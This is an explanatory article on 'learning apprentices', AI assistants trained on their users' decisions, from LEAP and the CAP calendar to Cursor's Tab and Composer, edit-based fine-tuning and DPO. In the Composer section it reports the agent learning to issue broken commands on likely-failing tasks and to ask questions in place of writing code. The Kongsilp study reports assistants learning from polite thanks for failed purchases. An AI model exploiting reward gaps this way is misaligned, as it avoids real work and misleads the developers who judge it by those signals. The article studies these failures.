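# Learning apprentices: AI systems that learn from the decisions of the people they assist

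## What a learning apprentice is

A learning apprentice is an AI system that helps a person with a task and learns from the decisions the person makes while using it. A doctor examines a patient or a programmer writes a function, much as they would with any other software, and the system offers suggestions. Unlike ordinary software, it also records the person's decisions, which its developers use to train the next version.

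*LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) defined learning apprentices as interactive advisory programs that acquire knowledge by observing how their users solve problems during normal work. The LEAP program assisted designers of computer chips, and a calendar assistant called CAP followed some years later. The idea was a response to what the field called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Expert programs of the period relied on facts and rules, and someone had to compile a set complete and correct enough for the program to perform well. A program that learned from its users' work would save its builders some of that labour.

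Three decades later, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, the computer scientist who had worked on LEAP, returned to the idea in *What can machine learning do?* (2017), a *Science* article about which kinds of work suit machine learning. They recall the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Almost nobody, for example, can state the rule they use to recognise a face, and a doctor who spots a cancer at a glance may be equally unable to explain how. A system that trains on decisions does not need the written rule if it has many decisions, each stored with the situation in which somebody made it.

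### Once round the loop

Suppose doctors at a skin clinic examine lesions (moles and other marks on the skin). They decide whether to flag each one as a possible melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, or clear it as harmless.

The loop begins when a doctor photographs a lesion and the assistant suggests "flag" or "clear". The doctor looks at the lesion and the suggestion, then accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Changing or rejecting it is called an *override*. In every case, her decision determines what happens to the patient. The software then stores the photograph with her decision. This pair, a situation and what the person decided in it, is called a *captured decision*. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the developers retrain the model on the old and new ones. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output for each photograph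 comes closer to the recorded decision. The clinic then installs the retrained model, which produces the suggestion for the next patient.

That suggestion ought to be better than the last, but the loop doesn't guarantee it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a program that writes and edits software at a programmer's request. They note that an updated model can be worse than its predecessor in unexpected ways, so they test each update before releasing it. One full round of the loop takes about five hours.

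Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, goes through this cycle even faster. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. All these figures are the company's own. The "RL" in both titles stands for reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some outputs and penalises others. For Tab, a suggestion that the programmer accepts counts as a reward, and one that the programmer rejects counts as a penalty. Tab therefore learns from people's decisions somewhat differently from the clinic's assistant, which is trained to reproduce them.

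Repeated retraining also helps a system keep up with change. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell point out that machine learning generally works well only while new cases resemble the training data. When the cases change, the developers usually have to retrain the system, and their success depends on how quickly new examples arrive compared with how quickly the cases change. Spam filters keep up with spammers well partly because so much new email comes in. A learning apprentice gets its new examples as a by-product of the work it assists.

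### Examples and labels

A *training example* pairs an input with the answer that the model should learn to give for it, called the *label*. In the clinic, the input is a photograph and the label is a word such as "melanoma" or "harmless". After training on many such pairs, a model can give an answer for a new photograph.

The source of a label matters a great deal for a learning apprentice. A *human label* records what a person judged or did. An *outcome label*, also commonly called *ground truth*, records how the case turned out, which somebody must establish independently of the decision the model is learning to make.

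One lesion can have both a human label and an outcome label. For example, a doctor looks at a mole and clears it, so its human label is "harmless". Some months later a surgeon removes the mole anyway, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and finds melanoma, which becomes the outcome label. The pathologist can also make mistakes, but the finding is based on tissue that the first doctor never saw, and it doesn't depend on her decision.

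Developers can use the same photographs to train a model to predict either what a doctor would decide about a lesion, using the human label, or what the lesion is, using the outcome label. The first approach is *imitation*, the training of a model to reproduce recorded human decisions. A captured decision supplies only the human label, so developers must get the outcome label from another source, usually later and at extra cost. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell list psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases among the domains where this ground truth can be difficult to obtain.

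### The claims of 2017

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell discussed the learning apprentice in only two paragraphs. They thought the approach was particularly relevant to estimating how fast automation would proceed, and said it had already led to new kinds of business models. They then made more specific claims about its abilities, and hedged each one.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell first noted that a system that mimics human decisions can learn from the combined data of all the people it assists, which could perhaps lead it to outperform each individual on the team that trains it. In a clinic with ten doctors, for example, each doctor mainly sees her own patients, while the model trains on data from the patients of all ten. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell did not claim that the system would outperform the whole team working on a case together.

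They then named two possible limits. One is the skill of the team, because a model that trains on the decisions of mediocre doctors may improve only as far as those decisions allow. The other is the "online availability of relevant decision variables", meaning whether the facts that people use in deciding reach the computer. A doctor may clear a lesion because the patient mentions that it has looked the same for twenty years. If nobody types that into the record, the model receives the photograph and the decision but not the reason for the decision.

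Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also wrote that when the computer has independent evidence of the right decision, it may be possible to improve on human decisions and then to help the people themselves improve. They gave the example of skin cancer, citing a dermatology study from the same year, and said that training on later biopsy results can produce programs more accurate than doctors. Elsewhere in the article, they explained that a system that captures people's decisions may learn to mimic them without reaching the best overall performance, because people decide imperfectly. It is better to have a measure of the result one actually wants, which for traffic lights would be the flow of cars through the whole city rather than at one intersection.

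The article is a policy essay and reports no experiment with a learning apprentice. The dermatology study supported the claim about ground truth, but the two paragraphs cite no test of the claims about pooled experience and the limits of the team's skill, so in 2017 these were reasoned conjectures. They also partly conflict, since a system that cannot exceed the skill of its teachers would seem unable to outperform them. Both can be true if the team as a whole has more skill than its best member. Whether a model can learn that extra skill from individual decisions depends on what kinds of mistakes the members make.

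### Two other meanings of "human in the loop"

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell mention that the learning apprentice is sometimes called "human in the loop", but people also use that phrase for arrangements that work quite differently.

In *active learning*, the model selects cases and a person labels them. The developers start with more unlabelled cases than anyone could go through. After some initial training, the model picks the cases where its predictions are least certain, and a person, often a paid one, labels them. The developers retrain the model on these labels, and it selects again. Because people label the most informative cases, the model can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, which helps where expert time is expensive.

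Active learning and learning apprentices both train on human answers, but they get those answers in different ways. In an active-learning project, a dermatologist might spend an evening labelling photographs that the model has chosen, with no patient waiting on her answer. A learning apprentice instead trains on the decisions she makes in the clinic for whichever patients come in. Each training example requires little or no extra work from her, though it may also add little, since the model will already handle many of the lesions well. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) object in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that active learning assumes people like to act as efficient labelling machines. Among developers of commercial assistants, Jain contrasts Cursor's practice with that of most other providers of language models, who train on fixed data sets or use paid labellers.

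In law and policy, "human in the loop" has another meaning: a person who acts as a safeguard and must be able to check and stop a system's output, such as a refused loan. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats human oversight of automated decisions as a protection for fundamental rights. According to the law firm DLA Piper, such oversight is a central requirement for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The EDPS checklist covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard what the system produces. It also covers logs, but a log kept for auditors is not yet a training set. If the operator's corrections are never used for training, the system will make the same mistake again, and the operator will have to catch it again.

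An approver and the user of a learning apprentice may therefore do exactly the same thing at the screen. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has users of both kinds. Under a policy in effect since 24 April 2026, GitHub trains its models on data from people with Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts, including the suggestions they accept or modify, unless they opt out. It does not train on data from Business and Enterprise accounts. If a programmer with a Pro account who has not opted out and a programmer with a Business account accept the same suggestion, only the first contributes a training example. The second still benefits from whatever the model learns from others.

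Natarajan and colleagues propose reserving "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people supply labels, advice or corrections. They suggest "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person is in charge and the AI supports her. In one of their examples, an assistant flags a prescription of oral steroids for a knee injury because the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or reply that acute pain takes priority, but the decision is hers. By this standard the clinic's assistant is AI in the loop, the reverse of the name that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell mention. The distinction is sensible, but it sorts systems only by who has control, and a learning apprentice must also be trained on the person's decisions.

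### The clinic in numbers

The invented clinic can also illustrate how to measure the quality of decisions. Suppose that its doctors read 1,000 lesions without an assistant, and that we know which 100 are melanomas and which 900 are harmless.

Two measures describe how well the doctors do. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that they correctly flag, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. Both are needed, since a doctor who flagged every lesion would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

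The clinic's doctors have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. They flag 80 of the 100 melanomas and miss 20. They clear 810 of the 900 harmless lesions and flag 90 by mistake.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

In all, the doctors flag 170 lesions, of which 80 are melanomas and 90 are harmless. They correctly flag those 80 melanomas and correctly clear 810 harmless lesions, so 890 of their 1,000 decisions are right. If the clinic captured every decision, its training set would contain 170 photographs with the human label "flag" and 830 with the human label "clear".

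## The first systems: a circuit designer's assistant and a calendar

LEAP learned from a user's circuit design only after proving that the design worked, while CAP, the calendar assistant, took whatever time or room the user chose as the right answer.

### The assistant underneath LEAP

LEAP was an addition to VEXED, a design aid for digital circuits. According to Steinberg (1987), one of LEAP's three creators, a circuit designer using VEXED began with an empty box, called a module, and a specification of the outputs it had to produce for given inputs. She then broke the module into smaller modules, and those into smaller ones, until only standard components remained. At each step, VEXED searched its rules for ways to split the module and listed those that applied.

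Each rule has an IF part and a THEN part. For example, one rule applies if a module's output depends on an input from an earlier moment, and its THEN part is to add a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that uses it later. In Steinberg's example, the design of a single memory cell, eight rules apply to the first step. The designer can pick one for VEXED to carry out, or ignore them all and draw the next step by hand.

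When designers drew a step by hand, it was often because VEXED had no rule for what they wanted. VEXED had about 50 rules, which covered most standard ways of building true-or-false logic in one type of chip. Steinberg estimated that a version useful to working designers would need fewer than 1,000. LEAP was meant to learn the missing rules from the steps that designers drew themselves.

### From one drawing to a general rule

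Mitchell and colleagues explained the method with a circuit of NOR gates. A NOR gate's output is on only when both of its inputs are off.

Suppose a designer needs a module with four inputs, a, b, c and d. Its output must be on when at least one of a and b is on and at least one of c and d is on:

(a OR b) AND (c OR d)

The assistant offers its advice, and the designer ignores it. She connects a and b to one NOR gate and c and d to another, then feeds the outputs of both into a third. LEAP now has a specification and a circuit, and it tries to prove that the circuit meets the specification. It replaces each gate with its definition and simplifies the result:

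NOR(NOR(a, b), NOR(c, d))
= NOT(NOT(a OR b) OR NOT(c OR d))
= (a OR b) AND (c OR d)

The last line follows from De Morgan's law, a standard rule of logic, by which NOT(NOT X OR NOT Y) is the same as X AND Y. The result matches the specification, so the circuit works.

LEAP then goes back through the proof to find which details of the case were needed. The proof used the three gates, their connections and the form of the specification, but not the names of the four signals, where they came from or what the rest of the chip was for. LEAP drops the unused details and stores a general rule: IF a module must compute (P OR Q) AND (R OR S), where P, Q, R and S are any true-or-false signals, THEN build it from three NOR gates connected in this way. The next designer who needs a module of that form will find the rule among the suggestions.

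This technique, known as explanation-based learning, can derive a general rule from a single example. A program that only compared recorded designs would need many of them to learn that the form of the specification matters rather than the names of the signals.

### What the proof guards against

Suppose the designer mistakenly draws an OR gate in place of the last NOR gate. When all four inputs are off, the first two gates are both on, so the output is on, but the specification requires it to be off. The proof fails, and LEAP learns no rule from the drawing. A program that copied its users without checking their work would have stored the faulty design and might later have suggested it to someone else.

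This protection doesn't cover mistakes in the specification. If the designer asks for the wrong function, LEAP can prove that her circuit computes it, but the circuit will still be useless to her. Reasoning about circuits in this way was also slow on the computers of the time. After each design step, VEXED worked out what the choice implied for the rest of the circuit. Steinberg reports that this took five to ten minutes for a full adder, a small circuit that adds binary digits.

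More fundamentally, a proof needs a theory from which the right answer follows, and Mitchell and colleagues thought medical diagnosis lacked one. A NOR gate's behaviour follows from its definition, but no comparable laws establish from a mole's colour and outline that it is a melanoma. Much of what doctors know about such signs is which ones make a disease more likely. So when a doctor at the skin clinic clears a lesion, a program has no theory from which to prove that she was right.

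### Working circuits and good circuits

A proof that a circuit works does not show that it is a good one. VEXED's rules described correct ways to build a module but did not rank them. Steinberg considered this an advantage for learning. Because a rule did not have to specify when it was the best choice, a program could infer the rule fairly easily by watching a designer at work.

The disadvantage became clear when about ten teams of students used VEXED for a homework assignment. Nearly all of them completed their circuits, and the few who failed had run into bugs in the program. But some of the finished circuits were "wildly sub-optimal" and used far more transistors than they needed. Steinberg suggests this was partly because the students were inexperienced and found the descriptions of the rules hard to understand. Another possible reason he gives is that VEXED showed how earlier choices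 limited the current one, but not how each option would limit later choices. Steinberg himself got much better designs out of the program, though he had to think very hard.

The homework tested VEXED without LEAP. If one of those students had drawn a wasteful circuit by hand with LEAP running, LEAP could have proved that the circuit worked and stored her method as a rule, because the proof would have ruled out errors of logic but not poor design choices.

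LEAP was still under development when Mitchell and colleagues described it in 1985, and two years later Steinberg wrote that a first version was almost finished. Mahadevan, Mitchell and colleagues gave a fuller account in *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (1993). By then LEAP also learned which method to recommend when several would work.

LEAP needed a theory of circuit cost for this, but had only part of one. Mahadevan and colleagues therefore extended explanation-based learning to incomplete theories that contain *determinations*. A determination states that one thing fixes another without stating how. For example, a program might have a rule that a gate's type fixes its area on the chip, but no areas for particular types. Given the area of one NOR gate, it can infer the area of every other NOR gate. LEAP used this method to extend its theory of cost and to learn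 rules for ranking competing designs.

In an experiment, LEAP learned what Mahadevan and colleagues call a significant subset of a handmade set of rules for Boolean circuits. This is direct evidence on the problem LEAP was meant to solve, because people had previously had to write these rules themselves. The experiment was not a trial with working designers, so it could not show how much labour the program saved or whether it led to better chips. It also exposed some of LEAP's limitations.

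### A calendar that learned overnight

Arranging meetings has even less theory behind it than medicine. No law determines whether a professor should see a student for an hour in her office or for half an hour in a seminar room. That depends on habits, which differ from person to person. Handwritten rules were therefore particularly laborious for personal assistants, because each user would have needed a separate set and somebody to maintain it.

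CAP, short for Calendar Apprentice, learned these habits from the calendar. A secretary began using it in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings, and its developers considered it the first learning apprentice to enter routine use. Tom Mitchell and four co-authors described the system in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). By then, its users had used it for a combined total of about five years, and it had learned several thousand rules.

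Each meeting in the calendar became a training example. An invented entry shows the kind of information involved:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Attendee | J. Chen |
| Attendee's position | Graduate student |
| Attendee's department | Computer science |
| Day | Tuesday |
| Start time | 2:00 pm |
| Duration | 60 minutes |
| Location | Professor's office |

The details about J. Chen describe the situation. The day, time, duration and location are the user's decisions, and CAP suggested values for them as she entered the meeting. She could accept a suggestion or type something else, and her final entry became the label.

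CAP learned at night, using 120 of the latest 180 meetings for training and the other 60 for testing. It built decision trees from the training meetings. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the attendee is a student, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. CAP turned the trees into rules by writing out each path from the first question to a prediction. One rule might be "IF the attendee is a graduate student and nobody else is coming, THEN the meeting lasts 60 minutes."

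The 60 test meetings were meant to catch rules based on coincidence. If the only two meetings with visitors from another university were both on a Thursday, a tree could turn that into a rule, but the rule would probably fail on meetings that weren't used to build it. CAP also tracked how well its rules did on new meetings and ranked them by that later success, so a rule that had looked good on the night CAP learned it would drop in the ranking if the user's later choices contradicted it.

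The limit of 180 meetings was a compromise. With fewer, CAP would have had little evidence about any particular kind of meeting, and with many more, it would have learned from habits the user had already dropped. At a university, a new semester can change half the week, making last term's schedule a poor guide to this term's.

### How well CAP predicted

The percentage of CAP's suggestions that matched what the user entered should be compared with a baseline, because it can mislead on its own. If 60 of every 100 meetings take place in the same office, a program that always suggests that office will be right 60% of the time without using any information about the individual meetings. A learned rule should at least beat this default guess. A harder test is to compare it with rules written by a person for the same task. In early experiments on two features of meetings, CAP's developers found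 that its learned rules performed about as well as handwritten ones.

Avrim Blum, a computer scientist, later got better results when he reanalysed CAP's records in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (1997). The algorithms in his title combine the votes of many simple predictors. When a predictor is wrong, the algorithm can reduce the weight of its vote, so unreliable predictors gradually lose influence. The algorithms adjust these weights meeting by meeting, so they don't need to build a new tree each night.

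On 1,685 examples, Blum's approach predicted the location correctly 75% of the time, against 64% for CAP. Both methods learned from the same decisions, so at least some of CAP's errors were due to its learning method and not to erratic users or missing information. Blum's approach still got a quarter of the locations wrong. Some of those locations may have depended on facts that never reached the calendar, such as a phone call saying the usual room was taken. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell later described this limit as the availability of decision variables.

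Calendar suggestions can be useful even if only 64% of them are right. A correct suggestion saves the user some typing, and after a wrong one she just types what she would have typed anyway, which gives CAP another example to learn from. A wrong suggestion about a melanoma could do far more harm, so an accuracy figure means little until one knows how much harm the mistakes do.

### Agents with two thresholds

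CAP left every calendar entry to its user. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described email and calendar assistants that could also act on their own once they had enough experience. These assistants stored each situation with the action the user took in it, but did not turn these records into rules. When a new email arrived, the assistant found the most similar stored situations, for example the closest five, and predicted an action from what the user had done in them. A feature such as the sender got more weight if it had predicted the user's past actions well.

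The assistant also calculated how confident it should be. Confidence was high when the matching cases were close to the new one, agreed with each other and were numerous. In symbols, with N as the number of cases it consulted:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of sufficiently close cases with that action. The values d₂ and n₂ are defined the same way for cases with a different action. Suppose the assistant consults five cases. In three close cases, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, the user filed the email. In a fourth, at a distance of 0.6, the user deleted it. The fifth is too far away to count. The first part of the formula is about 0.89 and the second is 0.8, so the confidence is about 0.71.

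The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. The assistant made a suggestion when its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and could list what it had done in a report. A user could demand more confidence before the assistant deleted a message than before it filed one. Maes and Kozierok argued that this gradual start would help people trust the assistant, because they would have time to learn how it made its choices. The assistant could also justify a suggestion by pointing to similar cases in which the user had taken the same action.

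If the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, the assistant treated her choice as feedback, much as today's coding assistants use accepted and edited suggestions. It could also ask her whether the error came from its ratings of how important certain people or topics were to her, and correct those ratings. She could teach it directly by inventing an example, such as an email with only the sender filled in, and dragging it to the right folder.

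Maes and Kozierok write that such an assistant is worth having only if users' behaviour is repetitive and differs considerably from one user to another. Without repetition, the assistant has no pattern to learn. They add that if everyone behaves alike, it may work better to build the knowledge in from the start.

### Learning a preference and learning a fact

That last condition reflects a basic difference between CAP and LEAP. CAP learned preferences. If CAP suggested 60 minutes and the secretary entered 30, then 30 was correct, because the aim was to predict what she would enter. Nothing discovered later could make 60 the right answer, so the user's entries were the only labels CAP needed, and agreement with the user was the proper measure of its success.

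LEAP learned facts, at least in its rules about which circuits work. A circuit can give the wrong output even if its designer is satisfied with it. Counting how often LEAP agreed with its users would therefore have been a poor test, because it would have rewarded LEAP for repeating their errors. The proof let LEAP judge a designer's decision without relying on the designer. An outcome label does the same, but LEAP could have the proof as soon as the designer finished drawing, without waiting to see how a finished chip performed.

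The difference also affects how long the training data remain useful, and to whom. A proof about three NOR gates stays valid and applies to every designer, so one person's solution can help all the others, whereas a preference can change overnight and may apply to only one person. Because preferences change, CAP relied on recent meetings, and Maes and Kozierok's assistants deleted their oldest examples when the memory was full. Pooling data from many users, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell later saw as a possible strength, makes more sense for facts than for preferences.

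A single task can involve both facts and preferences. Whether a circuit works and how many transistors it uses are matters of fact, but how much extra cost a designer should accept for a faster chip depends on what she wants. The calendar task could have involved facts too. If the developers had designed CAP to choose durations that keep meetings from overrunning, the secretary's entry would no longer have been right by definition, and the developers would have needed a record of when each meeting ended.

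Whether a lesion is a melanoma is a question of fact, so the doctor at the skin clinic can be wrong in a way that the secretary could not. Unlike LEAP, the clinic's assistant cannot prove whether she is right when she makes the decision. If it trains only on her decisions, it has to treat each one as correct, as CAP did with decisions about meetings.

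## What today's assistants record and how they interpret it

CAP's records were easy to interpret, because whatever the secretary entered was the right answer. Assistants that write code, emails and replies to customers get a wider range of responses. People accept a suggestion, delete it, rewrite half of it, ask again, say thank you or say nothing. Developers have to decide what each response indicates about the assistant's work before they can train on it.

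### Accepted and rejected suggestions

When a coding assistant shows a suggestion, it can store the surrounding code, the suggestion and whether the programmer accepted it. An accepted suggestion easily becomes a training example, with the surrounding code as the input and the suggestion as the label. A rejected suggestion is harder to use because it doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead.

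Cursor's Tab learns from both through its rewards and penalties. Jain gives simplified values for them: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing the first and not the second. With these rewards, the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

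A positive reward makes the model more likely to repeat a suggestion in similar code, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The calculation behind these changes is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after every update the developers need reactions to the new version. This is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

Jain contrasts this with a method that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in GitHub's Copilot in 2022. A separate small model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted its main model to stop producing poor suggestions, which would make a filter unnecessary.

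According to Cursor, the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old version showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300 of them, the new version would show 790 and they would accept about 303, because the acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 38.4%. The number they rejected would fall from 700 to about 487. Cursor's figures don't show whether the resulting code was any better.

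A record of acceptances and rejections leaves out the reasons. A programmer may reject a suggestion because it is wrong, or because she has already started typing the same thing. She may accept one without checking it, or only because correcting it is quicker than writing from scratch.

Cursor partly avoids this problem in Composer, its coding agent, by checking later whether the agent's edits are still in the code. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a comparison between versions, this measure improved by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are also company figures. An edit that lasts is better evidence than a key press, although bad code can survive for a long time if nobody notices the fault.

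### One edited email

An edit contains more information than a rejection, because it shows what the person wanted instead. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, describe an assistant for organising university seminars. Their example follows Lee, a fictional PhD student who reads a draft invitation, corrects the format of the dates and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. With invented wording, the stored record might look like this:

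| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Invite Professor Smith to speak at our seminar. The free dates are 5 September and 4 October. |
| Assistant's draft | Dear Professor Smith, Could you give a talk at our seminar on 09/05 or 10/04? Best wishes, Lee |
| Lee's version | Dear Professor Smith, My advisor recommended you as a speaker. Could you give a talk at our seminar on 5 September or 4 October? Best wishes, Lee |

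*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to train language models on such records. The simpler one is imitation, which uses the request as the input and Lee's version as the label, and doesn't use the draft.

The other is to make a *preference pair*, which consists of one input and two answers, one of them marked as better. Here the request is the input, Lee's version is the preferred answer and the assistant's draft is the rejected one. The pair gives the training algorithm an example of what to avoid as well as what to produce.

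A common algorithm for such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model with a fixed copy from before training. Let r₁ be the probability that the model gives to Lee's version, divided by the probability that the fixed copy gives to it, and let r₂ be the same ratio for the draft. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log r₁ − log r₂))

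The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose, often 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If training makes Lee's version four times as likely as before and the draft half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.59 when β is 0.1. As training makes the preferred version in each of many pairs more likely relative to the other, the model gradually learns what the preferred answers have in common.

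Lee's record contains two different kinds of correction. One changes the date format, a preference the model can apply to every later email. The other adds the advisor's recommendation, a fact about one speaker that appears nowhere in the request. A model that trains on many edits like the second may learn that invitations should mention a recommendation, and then invent one for a speaker whom nobody recommended. The record doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, since it stores both as differences between two texts. To prevent the mistake, someone would have to add the missing fact to the request before training, or leave the sentence about the recommendation out of the label.

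DoubleAgents makes such errors easier to catch by turning edits into written policies, email templates and "stop hooks", which are conditions under which the assistant must ask the user. In the example, a speaker asks to give her talk by video, which no policy covers. The assistant asks Lee, who allows it, and the system adds a rule for later requests. Lee can read that rule and correct it, which he couldn't do with a change to a model's internal numbers. Long and colleagues tested the system with ten people over two days and in three real deployments. Participants became more comfortable handing tasks over to it, but still wanted control when the situation was uncertain.

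A system can also infer a user's preferences from edits without asking her. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for writing assistants. The user's preferences are unstated and depend on the kind of document, and the assistant tries to work them out from her edits so that later drafts need fewer.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a user simulated by GPT-4, then a leading language model. When they asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already matched the user's preferences. So they had it first decide whether the draft was satisfactory, and edit only if it wasn't.

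Their main measure was the total amount of editing, based on the *edit distance* between each draft and the user's version, which is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A shorter distance usually means less work for the user, but it is a poor guide to how serious a mistake was. If each word is one token, changing "the lesion is harmless" to "the lesion is not harmless" is a distance of 1, while changing "kind regards" to "best wishes" is a distance of 2.

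*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* continued this line of work with a theoretical analysis and with training on stored logs. It also allowed for later users having different preferences from the people whose edits are in the logs. For example, if one of Lee's colleagues prefers 09/05, training on Lee's edits will make that colleague's drafts worse. The experiments again used simulated users.

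### Repeated requests, thanks and silence

In a conversation, the user's next message may be the only sign of whether the assistant did well. The software stores the request, the answer and the message that followed. If the user repeats the request, the first answer probably failed. If the assistant tries again and the user is satisfied, the developers also get a preference pair, with the second answer preferred and the first rejected.

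Follow-up messages make little sense without the rest of the conversation. For *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. One user had asked the chatbot to make "this" simple enough for a primary school student, and only the previous answer showed what "this" was. Another refined an instruction until it worked, then reused it in later requests. The participants thought an instruction was worth keeping only if it reliably gave good results. A repeated request can therefore mean that the assistant failed, that the user has found a better way to ask, or that she is reusing an instruction that worked before.

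Thanks are ambiguous in a different way, because people thank others for their effort as well as for the result. Even when they give thanks for the result, they may be mistaken about it. A patient may thank a doctor for saying that a mole is harmless, and later learn that it is a melanoma.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because a user who leaves without responding may be satisfied, may have given up or may have been called away. Developers can discard such cases, but discarding data can have side effects, as Cursor found with its model Composer. Composer works by issuing commands, for instance to read a file, and its developers at first excluded any example with an invalid command from training. Jackson and colleagues explain that the model therefore received no penalty when it failed with an invalid command. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely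 to fail. The developers then began to count those commands as failures.

A similar problem arose because Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, but the agent would have written less and less code if the developers hadn't changed the reward.

### When the assistant learns from politeness

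A single misread message does little harm in a large data set, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found that it can do much more in a small assistant that trains every night on a handful of examples. The study used 127 simulated runs of up to a year, with language models of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Models this small can run on a phone or laptop, so they could in principle learn from their user without sending her data elsewhere.

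Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the assistant received 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A "judge" then selected the attempts good enough to learn from, which Kongsilp calls lessons. At night, a training program adjusted a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, to make the model more likely to repeat those attempts. The assistant regularly took a test of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

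Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | What makes the selection | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The shop's own score | How well the purchase matched the request |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, so misreading is impossible |
| Self | The assistant's own model | Its steps and its purchase |
| Both | The assistant's own model | Its steps, its purchase and the user's words |
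| Sense | A separate model that never changes | The request and the user's next move and words |

The oracle supplies outcome labels, which an assistant in a real home or office would rarely have by the end of the day. For every judge except the oracle, a rejected attempt led to one retry. If the judge accepted the retry, it became a lesson and the preferred half of a preference pair.

The first experiment ran for 14 days without the sense. Assistants that trained on the oracle's selections averaged a score of 63 at the end, compared with 14 for assistants that never trained. Those that judged themselves averaged 55 after a week but then fell to 27, and those that also used the user's words fell from 45 to 23. Assistants that trained on the stated verdict averaged 42 from at most seven lessons per run, though results varied widely between runs.

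Kongsilp then extended the "both" condition to a year in five new runs. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single oracle run ended at 61. Four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline over 14 days.

The sense was meant to replace the assistant's judgment of its own work with a reading of the user's reaction. It gave each reaction a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or marked it as unclear. Clear praise counted as a full lesson, and in later versions plain acceptance counted as half a lesson. The assistant retried after a complaint such as "I said size 9" and learned nothing from silence. The first version did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to the result. Four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59.

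Kongsilp next made the simulated user more realistic, so that it replied vaguely and gave up politely, and tested a second version of the sense. In one case, the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The sense gave this reaction the top score, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

Three of the five runs fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned that night from one to three polite farewells of this kind. An assistant that had learned to buy nothing mostly failed, and users still thanked it for some of those failures, so it kept learning from them. Between 96% and 100% of what those three assistants learned came from failed attempts. The other two runs reached scores of 55 and 57.

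For the third version, Kongsilp split the question in two. The sense first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and gave a score only if it was. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that the sense misclassified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of real acceptances it recognised from 70% to 59%.

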